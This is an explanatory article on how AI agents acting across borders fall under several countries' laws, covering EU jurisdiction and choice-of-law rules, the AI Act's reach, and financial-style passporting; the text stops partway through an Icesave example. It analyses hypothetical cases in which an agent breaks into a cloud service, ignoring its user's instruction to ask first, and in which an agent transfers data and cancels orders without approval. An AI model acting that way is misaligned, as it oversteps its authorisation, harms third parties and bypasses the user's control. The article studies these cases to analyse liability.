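# Governing AI agents whose actions cross many legal jurisdictions at once

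## How an AI agent comes under several countries' laws at once

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or code, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent can find a flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay, whereas a chatbot might only suggest the flight. Most of these actions happen online, so a single task can touch several countries within a minute, but laws, licences and courts mostly operate within one country. Governing agents across jurisdictions therefore means settling which country's rules apply to a task, who checks the agent before it is used, and who can make somebody pay or stop when it does harm.

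There is no settled line between an ordinary program and an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to, among other things, make at least three tool calls by itself and be able to change things on a computer, not just produce text. For legal purposes, the ability to act is probably what matters most. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of local lawyers, contrasts agents with generative AI, which tends to produce output that a person then acts on. That person is in some country and subject to its law. When no person takes the individual steps, a court has to look for someone else to hold responsible, who may well be abroad.

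Agents of this kind reached ordinary consumers in large numbers in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops, sends email and books travel, in the United States and Canada. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people there had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them, or at least 2.5 million, use theirs daily, and the average purchase is over $200. OpenAI's rival product, Dots, also browses, emails and buys. On 2 December, OpenAI opened it to cheaper subscriptions and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Use was already fairly widespread before either launch. CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds* describes an EY survey of more than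 18,000 people in 23 markets, in which 10% had let an agent buy something for them.

### Who stands behind an agent

An AI agent usually involves at least three parties. The developer builds the model on which the agent runs. The deployer turns that model into a working agent and uses it or offers it to others. The user is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. Where the difference between developer and deployer does not matter, "operator" means whichever of them runs the agent at the time. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with Dots. IMDA has a longer list, which separates firms that supply tools, firms that supply platforms for building agents, and firms that build on those platforms. It also includes third parties whom an agent can hurt. They matter here because they have usually signed no contract. A deployer and a user can agree by contract how to divide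 the risk between themselves, but a third party generally cannot enforce that contract.

With so many parties, it is hard to say who was responsible for preventing a given mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, calls this the many-hands problem. HubSpot's agent builder, one of the products Staufer and colleagues examined closely, is a good example. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its business customers will use their agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. None of the companies has much control over what happens when its agent calls an outside tool.

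IMDA's working group considered a hypothetical case in which a woman asks her assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other people's documents in the process. She had told the agent to ask before any high-impact step, but it went ahead without asking because it inferred that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The lawyers thought it possible that every company involved had taken reasonable care and the harm still happened. They analysed the case mainly under Singapore's law and mentioned only briefly that the parties may not all be in Singapore.

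In practice they will often be in different countries. US companies made 21 of the 30 agents in the index, and 13 of the 30 came from firms registered in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate. Chinese companies made five. The rest came from places such as Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. Since nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, even a European deployer is likely to depend on an American developer.

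### How one task scatters across borders

Tools are harder to locate than the companies, which at least have addresses. A tool here is an outside program that the agent can call, such as a search service, a database or a payment system, and it runs on a server that may belong to anyone. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 17 online marketplaces for servers that follow the standard. One, run by the Chinese company Baidu, offered more than 44,000 servers, and a Canadian one offered more than 28,000. The servers may be in different countries from the marketplace that lists them, so a user who picks a tool from a Canadian marketplace may be sending data almost anywhere.

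Some of these servers also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey, found that 193 of 464 tool servers were unreachable about three days after they were confirmed to work. Many were probably temporary deployments on shared hosting, and tools that a business pays for should last longer. Still, a regulator trying to trace data a month later may find no server at the address.

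The user often does not see any of this happen. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an instruction to reschedule client meetings, which can set off calendar lookups, queries across several systems and outgoing messages, with no human decision at any step. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that personal data can reach third parties when an agent calls internet services, and that an organisation without proper controls loses track of who processes what, and where. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that if an agent brings in new recipients or new transfers abroad, the organisation must tell the people whose data it is. To do so, it needs to know which countries the data went to.

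### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power over people, property and conduct. International lawyers divide it into three kinds, because a state can easily have one without the others. In *Jurisdiction of States*, Oxman (2007) describes the three kinds as follows.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct. The EU uses this power when it applies the AI Act to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market.

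Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to judge conduct. In 2000 a French court used this power against Yahoo, an American company, ordering it to take steps to prevent sales of Nazi merchandise through its auction site. The court did so even though the site's servers were in the United States and it mainly served Americans.

Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by seizing a bank account. It normally ends at the state's border. A state's officials may not arrest someone, seize property or perform any other governmental act in another state without that state's consent.

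A state needs a real connection to a matter before it can make rules about it. The two basic connections are territory (the conduct, person or thing is in the state) and nationality (the person or company belongs to the state). A third is effects (someone acts in one country and causes injury in another). The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law for American courts, requires the effect to be substantial or intended to be. Several states can meet these tests at once, and the tests don't determine which state's law takes priority.

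### A worked case

Suppose a small-business owner in Portugal uses an agent to deal with orders and customers. A Delaware company sells the agent, which runs on servers in Ireland and uses a model from a developer in California. During one task, the agent sends customers' personal data to a tool server in India and then wrongly cancels orders at a German firm, both without anyone's approval. The German firm loses €40,000.

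Five states have a plausible claim to regulate, judge or enforce:

| State | Connection with the case | What it could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The loss fell there | Apply its own law on compensation; hear the firm's claim; seize assets that a defendant keeps in Germany |
| Portugal | The user is there, and probably the customers | Regulate how the user handles the data; hear a claim against the user; collect from the user |
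| Ireland | The servers stand there | Regulate what happens on the servers; order the hosting company to keep records or cut the agent off |
| United States | The deployer and the developer are American companies | Regulate both wherever they act; hear claims against them; reach most of their assets |
| India | The tool server stands there and received the data | Regulate whoever runs the server; order them to delete the data or hand it over |

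The EU's AI and data protection laws apply in Portugal, Ireland and Germany, in addition to each country's own laws. In the United States, by contrast, most AI regulation comes from individual states, so the laws of both California and Delaware may apply. If some of the customers live in Brazil, Brazilian law could apply too.

These claims vary in strength. Germany's is strong if the question is compensation, because, as Oxman notes, most countries have long accepted that the place of injury may apply its own law to decide whether the person who caused the injury must pay. It is weaker if Germany wants to regulate or punish the American companies, because the effect was purely economic, and states have quarrelled most over applying the effects doctrine in such cases. It is unclear whether €40,000 at one firm counts as "substantial". Ireland's claim is strong because the machines are on its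 soil, but Ireland has little at stake, and the deployer could move to servers in another country next month. India may be the only state that can get the data back.

EU rules on judgments would make a German ruling enforceable in Portugal and Ireland, and so against the user, who is the easiest party to reach and perhaps the least to blame. Those rules would not make it enforceable in Delaware. Unless the American companies keep assets in Europe, the country with the best reason to act has little to seize, and the United States, where most of the assets are, has suffered no loss.

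An agent can also fall under several bodies of law within each state, so the number of states understates the overlap. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that one agent deployment can involve data protection, consumer, financial, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property law together. A company that complies with American rules may still break European ones, and one state may even forbid what another requires.

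### How states can share the work

A few terms, mostly from finance and trade, describe how states can divide this work. The home state licenses or registers an operator or agent, and a host state is one where that operator or agent acts or has effects. If Ireland licensed the agent in the example, Ireland would be the home state and Germany a host state.

Harmonisation means that several states adopt the same rule, as Portugal, Ireland and Germany do under the AI Act.

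Under a mutual recognition agreement, each state accepts the other's approvals even if their rules differ. If China and the EU had such an agreement, an agent identity verified by Chinese authorities would also be accepted in Lisbon. No such agreement for agent identities existed anywhere by July 2026, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's identity system.

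Equivalence, called adequacy in data protection law, is one state's own finding that another's rules are good enough. The European Commission has found Japan's data protection adequate, for instance, so European firms can send personal data there without extra safeguards. Equivalence differs in practice from mutual recognition because the state making the finding can withdraw it and need not get anything in return.

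### Three questions and six views

For the German firm and everyone else in the example, the legal theory comes down to three practical questions.

A court would have to decide who is liable for the €40,000 and which country's law to use (the applicable law). Chambers holds that using an agent concentrates accountability on the deployer. IMDA's lawyers were less sure that the deployer would owe compensation, at least under the law of negligence, because a duty of care to every stranger would be a duty to the whole world.

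The EU requires some AI systems to be assessed before they are sold. American state laws require no prior approval, so a German authority may have no official American test result to accept or reject.

International law arguably obliges states to take care that agents on their territory do not harm people elsewhere, but it has no central enforcer. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, concedes in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that accountability ultimately depends on states and their domestic legal systems. To track whether those systems can cope, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes to rate countries on, among other things, whether they have a body that accepts cross-border AI complaints and whether they have ruled against foreign AI providers, or otherwise decided cases about them, since 2024.

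There are six main views on how to answer these questions:

- Each country should apply its own law to what an agent does or causes there, and leave the overlaps to courts and their existing rules for choosing an applicable law.
- A licence from one home state should work as a passport, that is, a right to do business in other states, as it does for banks within the EU.
- States should share technical rules and accept each other's type approvals, which are certificates, issued before sale, that cover every unit of a product design; many countries already do this for cars.
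- A treaty should set minimum standards and the terms on which agents may enter a country, much as treaties do for civil aviation.
- Each bloc should set its own conditions for access and judge for itself which foreign rules are good enough, on the model of the EU's rules for sending personal data abroad.
- Agents should first get an identity and an entry in a register, like ships and aircraft, because no rule helps much against an agent that nobody can trace to an operator.

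## The view that each country should apply its own law

People who hold this view think that most of the law for AI agents already exists. Germany, for example, has rules on compensation, consumer protection and personal data, and it can apply them to an agent that causes harm in Germany, just as it applies them to a foreign website or an imported machine. They see two remaining questions: which court hears a cross-border dispute, and which country's law that court uses. Private international law, which is much older than computers, already gives courts rules for answering both.

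### Why existing law might be enough

One argument for this view is that a state can apply its own law without anyone else's permission. Germany can protect a German firm under German law today, while a treaty on agents might take a decade. The Partnership on AI makes a similar argument about international law in Just Security, urging governments not to overlook existing technology-neutral rules, which took decades to negotiate, while they discuss new agreements for AI.

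Territorial law also protects people under rules they are likely to know. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, decides which country's law governs most claims outside contract. Its preamble justifies using the law of the place of damage as a fair balance between the party alleged to be liable and the party harmed. A company that sells an agent across Europe can expect it to do some harm in Germany and can set its prices accordingly. A German firm that has never heard of the company can buy insurance on the basis of German law. If the seller's home law applied instead, the firm's protection would depend on where the seller had chosen to incorporate.

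Finally, existing law ties every act to a person or an organisation, because it has no category for software that is itself liable. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* recounts how Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that a California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Rules like these prevent defendants from blaming the AI itself, but they don't settle which of several companies behind an agent should pay.

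Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, gives a more technical reason for confidence. It is hard to say where an agent is or where it made a mistake, but this rarely matters under Rome II because the court looks for the place of the damage, and the person or firm that suffered it usually has a clear location. Henckel concludes that the opacity and autonomy of AI have little effect on which country's law applies. She wrote before consumer agents were common, but her argument doesn't depend on how capable the system is.

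The European Parliament proposed the alternative, special rules for AI, in a draft regulation of October 2020. The draft would have applied wherever an AI system caused harm on EU territory, and it would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable (liable without fault). It was cruder than Rome II because it made no exception for two parties who live in the same country and had no escape clause for a case that mainly concerns another country. If a French company's low-risk agent had damaged a French tourist's property in Spain, Spanish law would have set the compensation, although both parties lived in France. The draft also did not cover harm outside the EU, so someone harmed in Brazil by a European agent would still have had to rely on Rome II. The draft never became law. The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability contained no special rules on which country's law applies,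 and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Which court hears the case

Suppose the German firm from the earlier example sues in Europe over its €40,000. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), or Brussels I Recast, determines which EU country's courts can hear the claim, at least if the defendant is in the EU.

Under Article 4, the firm can sue the Portuguese business owner in Portugal. For torts, which are wrongs outside contract, Article 7(2) also allows a claim in the courts of the place where the harmful event occurred. Since 1976, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has read this to mean either the place of the event that caused the damage or the place where the damage occurred, and the claimant can choose between them.

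In *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, Fossati applies this test to AI and finds both places hard to determine. For a defective product, the causal event happens where the manufacturer made the product. With AI, that could be where one company developed the algorithm, where another wrote the software around it, or where a third built it into a device. In a case about online advertising, the CJEU avoided a similar problem by ignoring the server's location and using the place where the company that decided to start the process was established. By analogy, the causal event in the claim against the owner is probably the decision, made in Portugal, to set the agent to work. The damage is probably in Germany, though this takes some argument.

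If the cancelled orders were the owner's own purchases from the German firm, the claim is contractual instead. For a sale of goods, Article 7(1) gives jurisdiction to the courts of the place of delivery, so the firm may have to sue in Portugal if the goods were on their way there.

The Delaware company is harder to sue because Article 7 of the regulation applies to a "person domiciled in a Member State", which the company is not. Treppoz (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that the EU has harmonised its rules only for defendants inside the EU. For other defendants, each member state mostly uses its own rules. Henckel considers this a serious gap, because the EU's AI Act places duties on foreign companies while a victim may find no EU court to hear a claim against them.

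How much the gap matters depends on the victim's country. German law has its own rule that a victim can sue where the tort occurred, so the German firm could probably sue the Delaware company in Germany. A victim in a country with narrower rules might have to sue in the United States. Consumers with a contract are better off, because Article 18 lets them use their home courts to sue a trader based anywhere in the world if the trader directs its business at their country.

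### Which country's law the court applies

Once a court has jurisdiction, it uses Rome II to determine which country's law applies. Under Article 4(1), this is the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the event that caused it took place or where its indirect consequences follow. If both parties live in the same country, Article 4(2) applies that country's law instead. Article 4(3), the escape clause, lets the court use another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for instance because the parties already had a contract there. Under Article 3, the applicable law can be that of a country outside the EU.

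In the example, none of the defendants shares the German firm's home country, and the firm has no contract with the Delaware company, so the applicable law depends on where the damage occurred.

If the agent had wrecked a machine in a German factory, the damage would have occurred in Germany. But the firm lost only money, and courts have struggled to decide where a financial loss occurs. The CJEU has considered the problem mostly in disputes over jurisdiction. In *Kronhofer*, as Mondaq's *The Digital Dice Roll* explains, it placed an investor's loss where the investment account was held, not where the investor lived. In *Kolassa*, it chose the investor's home, so long as the investor's bank was there too. In *VEB v BP*, it held that the account's location was not enough, because BP had no legal duty to report to investors in that country. The European Commission's *Report on the application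 of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) finds no clear rule in these decisions and warns that using them to choose the applicable law could leave a single wrong governed by many laws.

In January 2026, the CJEU ruled on the question under Rome II in *Wunner*. An Austrian had lost nearly €20,000 at an online casino whose operator had a licence in Malta but none in Austria. The operator was in liquidation, so he sued two of its directors personally. *Online games of chance* (2026), the CJEU's press release, explains that the loss occurred where the player habitually resides, so Austrian law would normally apply. *CJEU: Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2026), a comment from the European Association of Private International Law, notes that a literal reading of the ruling has an odd result, since Austrian law would apply to an Austrian who gambles online while on holiday in Malta, but not to one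 who gambles in a casino there.

*Wunner* helps the German firm only by analogy. The Court relied on Austria's ban on unlicensed gambling, which protects people who live there, and there is no similar ban on cancelling an order by mistake. Still, the firm's offices, its lost business and presumably its bank account are all in Germany, so a court would probably apply German law on any theory. If the firm banked in Luxembourg and shipped from a warehouse in Poland, the outcome would be much harder to predict.

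The ruling may matter more for small companies that sell agents. EAPIL concludes that limited liability now protects directors only as far as the tort law of the country where the damage occurs allows. For example, if an agent start-up in Malta went bankrupt after causing damage in Austria, Austrian law would normally determine whether the victim could make the start-up's directors pay. In a reply, Geert van Calster objects that the ruling gives too much weight to how claimants word their claims, which makes outcomes less predictable for defendants.

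Wording matters in the German firm's case too. If it argues that the agent was a defective product, Article 5 replaces Article 4. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and Fossati thinks that Article 5 now covers it as well.) The court then tries three countries in order:

1. the country where the victim habitually resides;
2. the country where the buyer acquired the product;
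3. the country where the damage occurred.

It takes the first of these in which the seller marketed the product. If the seller could not reasonably have foreseen marketing there, the seller's home law applies instead. According to Fossati, scholars read "marketed" broadly, so software that anyone can download counts as marketed everywhere. That leads to German law again. But if the Delaware company had sold the agent only in Portugal, the court would probably apply Portuguese law. In France, Spain and five other EU countries, courts instead use a 1973 Hague convention on product liability, and it is unclear whether that covers software.

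### What contracts can change

Article 14 of Rome II lets the parties to a tort claim choose the applicable law after the damage has happened. They can choose it beforehand only if they are all in business and negotiate the agreement freely. The German firm never dealt with the Delaware company, so the company's terms of service cannot prevent the firm from relying on German law.

Those terms do affect the Portuguese owner, who may have to compensate the German firm and then try to recover the money from the Delaware company. That recovery claim is contractual, so a separate regulation, Rome I, governs it. The preamble of Rome I calls the parties' freedom to choose the applicable law one of its cornerstones, and an American company's terms will usually choose the law of an American state. The owner could therefore have to pay under German law and recover little or nothing under Delaware law.

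A private user would have more protection. Under Article 6 of Rome I, a choice of Delaware law cannot deprive Portuguese consumers of the mandatory protection of Portuguese law if the company directs its business at Portugal. Henckel explains that the CJEU requires the trader to have shown an intention to do business with consumers there, for instance through its choice of language or currency, and that a website people in Portugal can open is not enough.

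The test fits shopping agents poorly. If an agent buys a lamp from a Korean shop that never sought European customers, the consumer may have no protection against the shop under Portuguese law. Before agents, the consumer would at least have known that the shop was foreign.

This scheme does not cover personal data, because Rome II excludes violations of privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the Portuguese customers whose data went to India a right to compensation. But it does not determine how much they should get, and each member state has its own rules for deciding which country's law determines the amount.

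### How American courts differ

American courts focus more on what the defendant did. A claimant can bring any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its main office. In other states, the claim must usually relate to the company's own deliberate dealings with that state. Harm suffered there is not enough by itself, though it often would be under Article 7(2).

The United States has no equivalent of Rome II, so each state has its own rules for choosing the applicable law. Courts in many states apply the law of the jurisdiction with the most significant relationship to the dispute, while California courts compare the interests of the jurisdictions involved. The German firm could sue the deployer in Delaware, and the court might well apply German law. The firm would be less able to predict the result, but it would be suing where the deployer's assets are more likely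 to be.

### How regulators reach foreign companies

Courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, while regulators try to prevent it, and the EU has given its regulators authority beyond its borders. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, as well as foreign companies if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". The 2026 amendments keep both provisions.

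Under the Act, a "provider" is a firm that puts a system or model on the market under its own name, such as the Delaware company in the example. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system professionally, such as the Portuguese owner.

The rule on output exists to stop firms from avoiding the Act by running AI systems abroad. *Recital 22* gives the example of a European firm that hires a company abroad to run a high-risk AI system on European data and send back the results. The system affects Europeans even though nobody has sold or used it in Europe. It is less clear how the rule applies to agents. If a Texas shop's agent emails a supplier in Germany on its own initiative, the output is arguably used in the EU. However, the recital refers to output that is *intended* for use there, and the shop may not have intended that.

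Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the authorities can contact and ask for documents. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must do the same, except for some open-source models. In the example, the Californian developer would probably need a representative, but the Delaware company probably would not, because an agent that handles orders is unlikely to count as high-risk. The regulator would then have a contact for the model but none for the agent that cancelled the orders.

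Some areas of law are harder to extend in this way. Copyright law traditionally applies only within a jurisdiction's borders, and Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, finds that this is hard to reconcile with the EU's ambition to set global standards for AI. An advisory body to the French culture ministry commissioned a study of the issue. EAPIL's *French Report on the Applicable Law to Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the question as whether EU copyright law applies to non-European models that are available in the EU.

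### What states owe each other

Domestic law does not cover the duties of the operator's home state. International law arguably fills this gap with the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take care that agents on its territory do no harm abroad. As the Partnership on AI explains in Just Security, the duty covers harm to private firms and individuals as well as to other states, and it applies whether the agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

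This helps the territorial view, because the home state is usually best placed to inspect an operator. If American authorities knew that an agent was damaging foreign businesses and did nothing, Germany would have grounds for complaint.

The duty is much less useful to the German firm. An agent's acts do not count as acts of the United States, and a state is usually responsible only for harm it could have foreseen, which is a problem when agents are unpredictable. The firm would also have to persuade the German government to pursue a €40,000 dispute. The Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* itself lists weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national laws as gaps in the existing system.

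### When the agent does not know where it is acting

To follow local law, an agent must identify which country's law applies. It often has only a web address or a tool's name, and neither reliably indicates a country.

Defenders can reply that a court determines the applicable law after the harm, when it knows who suffered and where, and that what the agent knew is mostly irrelevant. This is correct for compensation, but it does not help a deployer that wants its agent to obey the law in the first place.

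*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that agents could determine the jurisdiction themselves from live location data, information about the user or deployer, and the terms of contracts. They could then look up the relevant rules in a database kept up to date for each country. This seems feasible for the user's own country. It is harder for people and firms that the agent affects but that don't use it, such as the German firm.

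### When one act falls under many laws

The Commission's report concedes that an online tort can cause damage in many countries at once, so a court has to apply a "mosaic" of laws. Applying several countries' laws is slow and expensive because courts need translations and expert evidence on foreign law. If the Delaware company's agent had made the same mistake with 500 firms in 20 countries, a court hearing all the claims together might have to apply 20 laws.

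Some member states told the Commission that a court can divide such a case into batches, one for each law, and one state thought that the escape clause would normally lead to a single law. For online privacy and defamation claims, Dutch courts apply only the law of the place where the victim's interests are centred. This simplifies a claim by a single victim with losses in several countries, but it helps less when the victims are 500 firms, because each firm has its own centre of interests.

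Defenders of this view can fairly ask why AI companies should be treated differently from exporters, which have always had to cope with foreign laws. The difference is probably that a car maker chooses its export markets, while a company that sells an agent in Portugal may not have chosen to deal with Germany, even if the agent acts there.

### When two laws conflict

In a private lawsuit, conflicts between laws are manageable because the court picks one law to apply and can soften the result. Under Rome II's preamble, courts are to consider, where appropriate, the safety rules in the country where the defendant acted, so the Delaware company could point out that it had followed American rules. A court can also refuse to award excessive punitive damages under a foreign law.

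Each regulator applies its own country's law rather than choosing between laws in this way. If an American court ordered the Delaware company to preserve the Portuguese customers' data as evidence, and a Portuguese authority ordered the company to delete it, the company could not obey both. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that the patchwork of national frameworks can itself create cross-border harm or make it worse. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, goes further and calls liability regimes that stop at borders increasingly inadequate, because AI supply chains make cross-border harm normal. Both are right that territorial law coordinates nothing by itself. Its defenders can still say that a company facing incompatible orders can leave one of the countries.

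### Location filtering

An online service can leave a country by blocking users located there. Henckel suggests a similar remedy for AI systems, whose manufacturers can write limits on language or geography into the code. Before its final order against Yahoo in 2000, the French court asked experts whether Yahoo could identify French visitors. They estimated that it could recognise about 70% from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked visitors to state their nationality. Filters have improved since then, but users can still get around many of them with a virtual private network, which disguises their location.

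The larger problem is that these filters check the user's location. In the example, blocking every user in Germany would not have protected the German firm, because the user was in Portugal. To protect the firm, the agent would have to check each counterparty's location before each act and stop if it was unsure. That would require collecting more data about strangers, and the frequent stops would make the agent much less useful.

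There is no good public estimate of the burden of filtering by country, but much of it clearly falls on people in the countries that companies leave out. OpenAI kept Dots out of the European Economic Area until December 2026, and Meta launched Muse only in the United States and Canada, though both companies may have had other reasons. Smaller countries with unusual rules would probably wait longest. Filtering by country is also legally awkward inside the EU, since EU law generally forbids traders to turn customers away because of where they live.

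### Whether AI needs rules of its own

In its January 2025 report, the Commission judged that Rome II generally works well and that the time "may not yet be ripe" to add rules on AI. Most member states had little experience of cases involving AI, and some questioned whether a deliberately technology-neutral regulation should single it out. But the report came well before millions of people had agents that could spend their money, so the lack of cases was even then weak evidence against adding rules.

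The report also lists the parts of Rome II that most need further study: the exclusion of privacy, torts that cause damage in many countries at once, and purely economic loss. The running example involves privacy and purely economic loss, and it would also involve damage in many countries if the agent repeated its mistake elsewhere. Fixing these general problems would probably help victims of AI agents more than a special rule on AI would.

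Scholars disagree about how much needs to change. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts*, observes that EU instruments already address most of the choice-of-law issues for Portugal and Germany, and that similar national rules cover the rest. Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, argues that the EU has written detailed rules on AI safety and liability without aligning them with the rules on applicable law, and that enforcement may therefore become uneven across member states.

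Fossati thinks the current rules favour victims too much, since a company that offers AI online can rarely claim that it did not foresee a given market. Yet he would prefer new rules under which the victim's habitual residence decides both the court and the applicable law. This would hardly help companies with that problem, although they would face only one court and one law for each victim.

Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, would move furthest from the territorial view by basing liability on demonstrable control. Applied to agents, this test would probably make the Delaware company liable, because it could have required approval before any cancellation. The German firm would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company and a judgment that an American court would enforce.

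## The view that one home-country licence should be valid abroad, as in financial passporting

Territorial law mostly takes effect after the harm, when a victim has to find a court, a defendant and some assets. Under a passport system, the home state would act beforehand by licensing each operator, and would then supervise it on behalf of every country where the passport was valid. Banks, insurers and brokers have worked this way in Europe since the 1990s.

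Nobody seems to have worked out a detailed passport for AI agents, so this view has to draw on the financial precedent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closest with a proposal that would eventually require agents that act in public to do so through registered companies called A-corps. An A-corp would hold the agent's assets, and its registration would be traceable to a human owner. Other countries would recognise an A-corp that met minimum standards, much as they already recognise each other's companies, so one registered in Delaware could deal with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil.

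Other proposals cover only part of the idea. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may need something like an occupational licence to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, wants governments to recognise each other's test results, but that would approve a product rather than the company behind it.

### Why a single licence is attractive

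With one supervisor, it is clear who should have noticed a problem. A passport would also stop 27 national authorities from each examining the same operator under the same rules. It would not merge the different bodies of law that apply to an agent within one country, even though, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, they can "ask incompatible questions of the same system".

A passport would also save money. To serve the whole EU, a deployer would submit one application and 26 short notices instead of applying for 27 separate national licences. Small companies would gain most, as would small countries, which companies otherwise tend to enter last.

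Financial firms have used their passports heavily. In 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) counted 5,476 British firms with 336,421 passports between them, or about 61 each. (A firm needs a separate passport for each country and each type of business.)

The licence also makes enforcement easier, because the authority can revoke it. The operator's office, some of its managers and some of its money are in the home state, so that state does not need a foreign court's help. It can also require the operator to hold capital in Europe before selling anything, so that a victim such as the German firm in the running example has something to seize.

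### How a financial passport works

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied to crypto companies since 30 December 2024, is a recent and fairly simple example.

Passporting begins with common minimum rules, since few states would accept a licence that another state could grant on any terms it liked. MiCA sets the same requirements across the EU for management, complaints and the safekeeping of customers' assets. Companies also need minimum capital of €50,000 to €150,000, depending on their services.

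The company then applies to the authority of one member state. The company must have its registered office and do at least some of its business in that state, and at least one director must live in the EU. The licence lists the services the company may provide.

To enter another country, the company notifies its home authority, which has ten working days to pass the notice to the host state. The host state cannot refuse, and the company can start once it hears that the notice has been passed on, or at the latest 15 days after filing it.

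After that, the home authority does most of the supervision. For banks and brokers, the home state supervises the firm's capital and management, while the host state supervises how a local branch treats its customers. If a broker has no branch and deals with customers online, as most agents would, the home state is also responsible for how it treats them.

The host state keeps an emergency power to act against a crypto company. If it has clear grounds to suspect that the company is breaking the rules, it must first tell the home authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators. It can then act only if the home state's measures do not solve the problem.

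### What the UK lost when its passports ended

A passport requires states to belong to a group with common rules. States outside such a group have weaker options. Foster, in *The Magnificent Seven* (2024), sorts these by how far the host state relies on the home state's supervision. The main options compare with a passport as follows.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Basis for access | How access can end |
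|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | All member states together, by common law | The home state's licence | The home state withdraws the licence, or leaves the group |
| Mutual recognition agreement | The states that sign it | Each state trusts the other's supervision | A state leaves under the agreement's terms |
| Equivalence | The host state alone | The host state finds the home state's rules good enough | The host state withdraws its finding |
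| Exemption | The host state alone | None, or a few conditions on the firm | The host state changes its law |

British firms lost their passports on 31 December 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. British and EU financial rules were almost identical that day, but this did not entitle the firms to equivalence. The EU granted temporary equivalence, since extended to June 2028, to British clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and which European banks could not easily replace. It did not grant equivalence to British stock exchanges. In January 2021, Amsterdam overtook London as Europe's largest centre for share trading, averaging €9.2 billion a day against London's €8.6 billion. EU law has no equivalence procedure for some services, such as taking deposits from the public.

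The UK lets foreign firms provide some services without a British licence, but, as Foster notes, such exemptions give British firms no access abroad in return. A mutual recognition agreement would give them that access. World Trade Organization rules allow such an agreement for finance alone, without a wider trade deal, but Foster found very few of them.

Equivalence can also become a bargaining tool. The EU let its equivalence finding for Swiss stock exchanges lapse in June 2019, during a dispute with Switzerland over a general treaty. The dispute had little to do with how the exchanges were run. An agent company that relied on equivalence would run the same risk, as companies that rely on the EU's adequacy decisions for personal data already do.

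It also matters how regulators compare foreign rules with their own. *A hard reset* (2025), from the derivatives trade body FIA, objects that after the 2008 crisis regulators stopped asking whether foreign rules produced similar results and began comparing them line by line. It calls for a return to comparing results. FIA's members would benefit from that, but the argument has some force for AI, since few countries have detailed rules to compare. However, regulators have no figures for agents comparable to a bank's capital or a fund's losses.

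### Icesave and the guarantee that fell short

The best-known failure of financial passporting involved Icesave, the online savings accounts that the Icelandic bank Landsbanki began offering in Britain in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. Iceland is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, so the bank needed only its Icelandic licence. Iceland supervised the bank's solvency, and an Icelandic fund guaranteed about the first €20,000 of each customer's savings.

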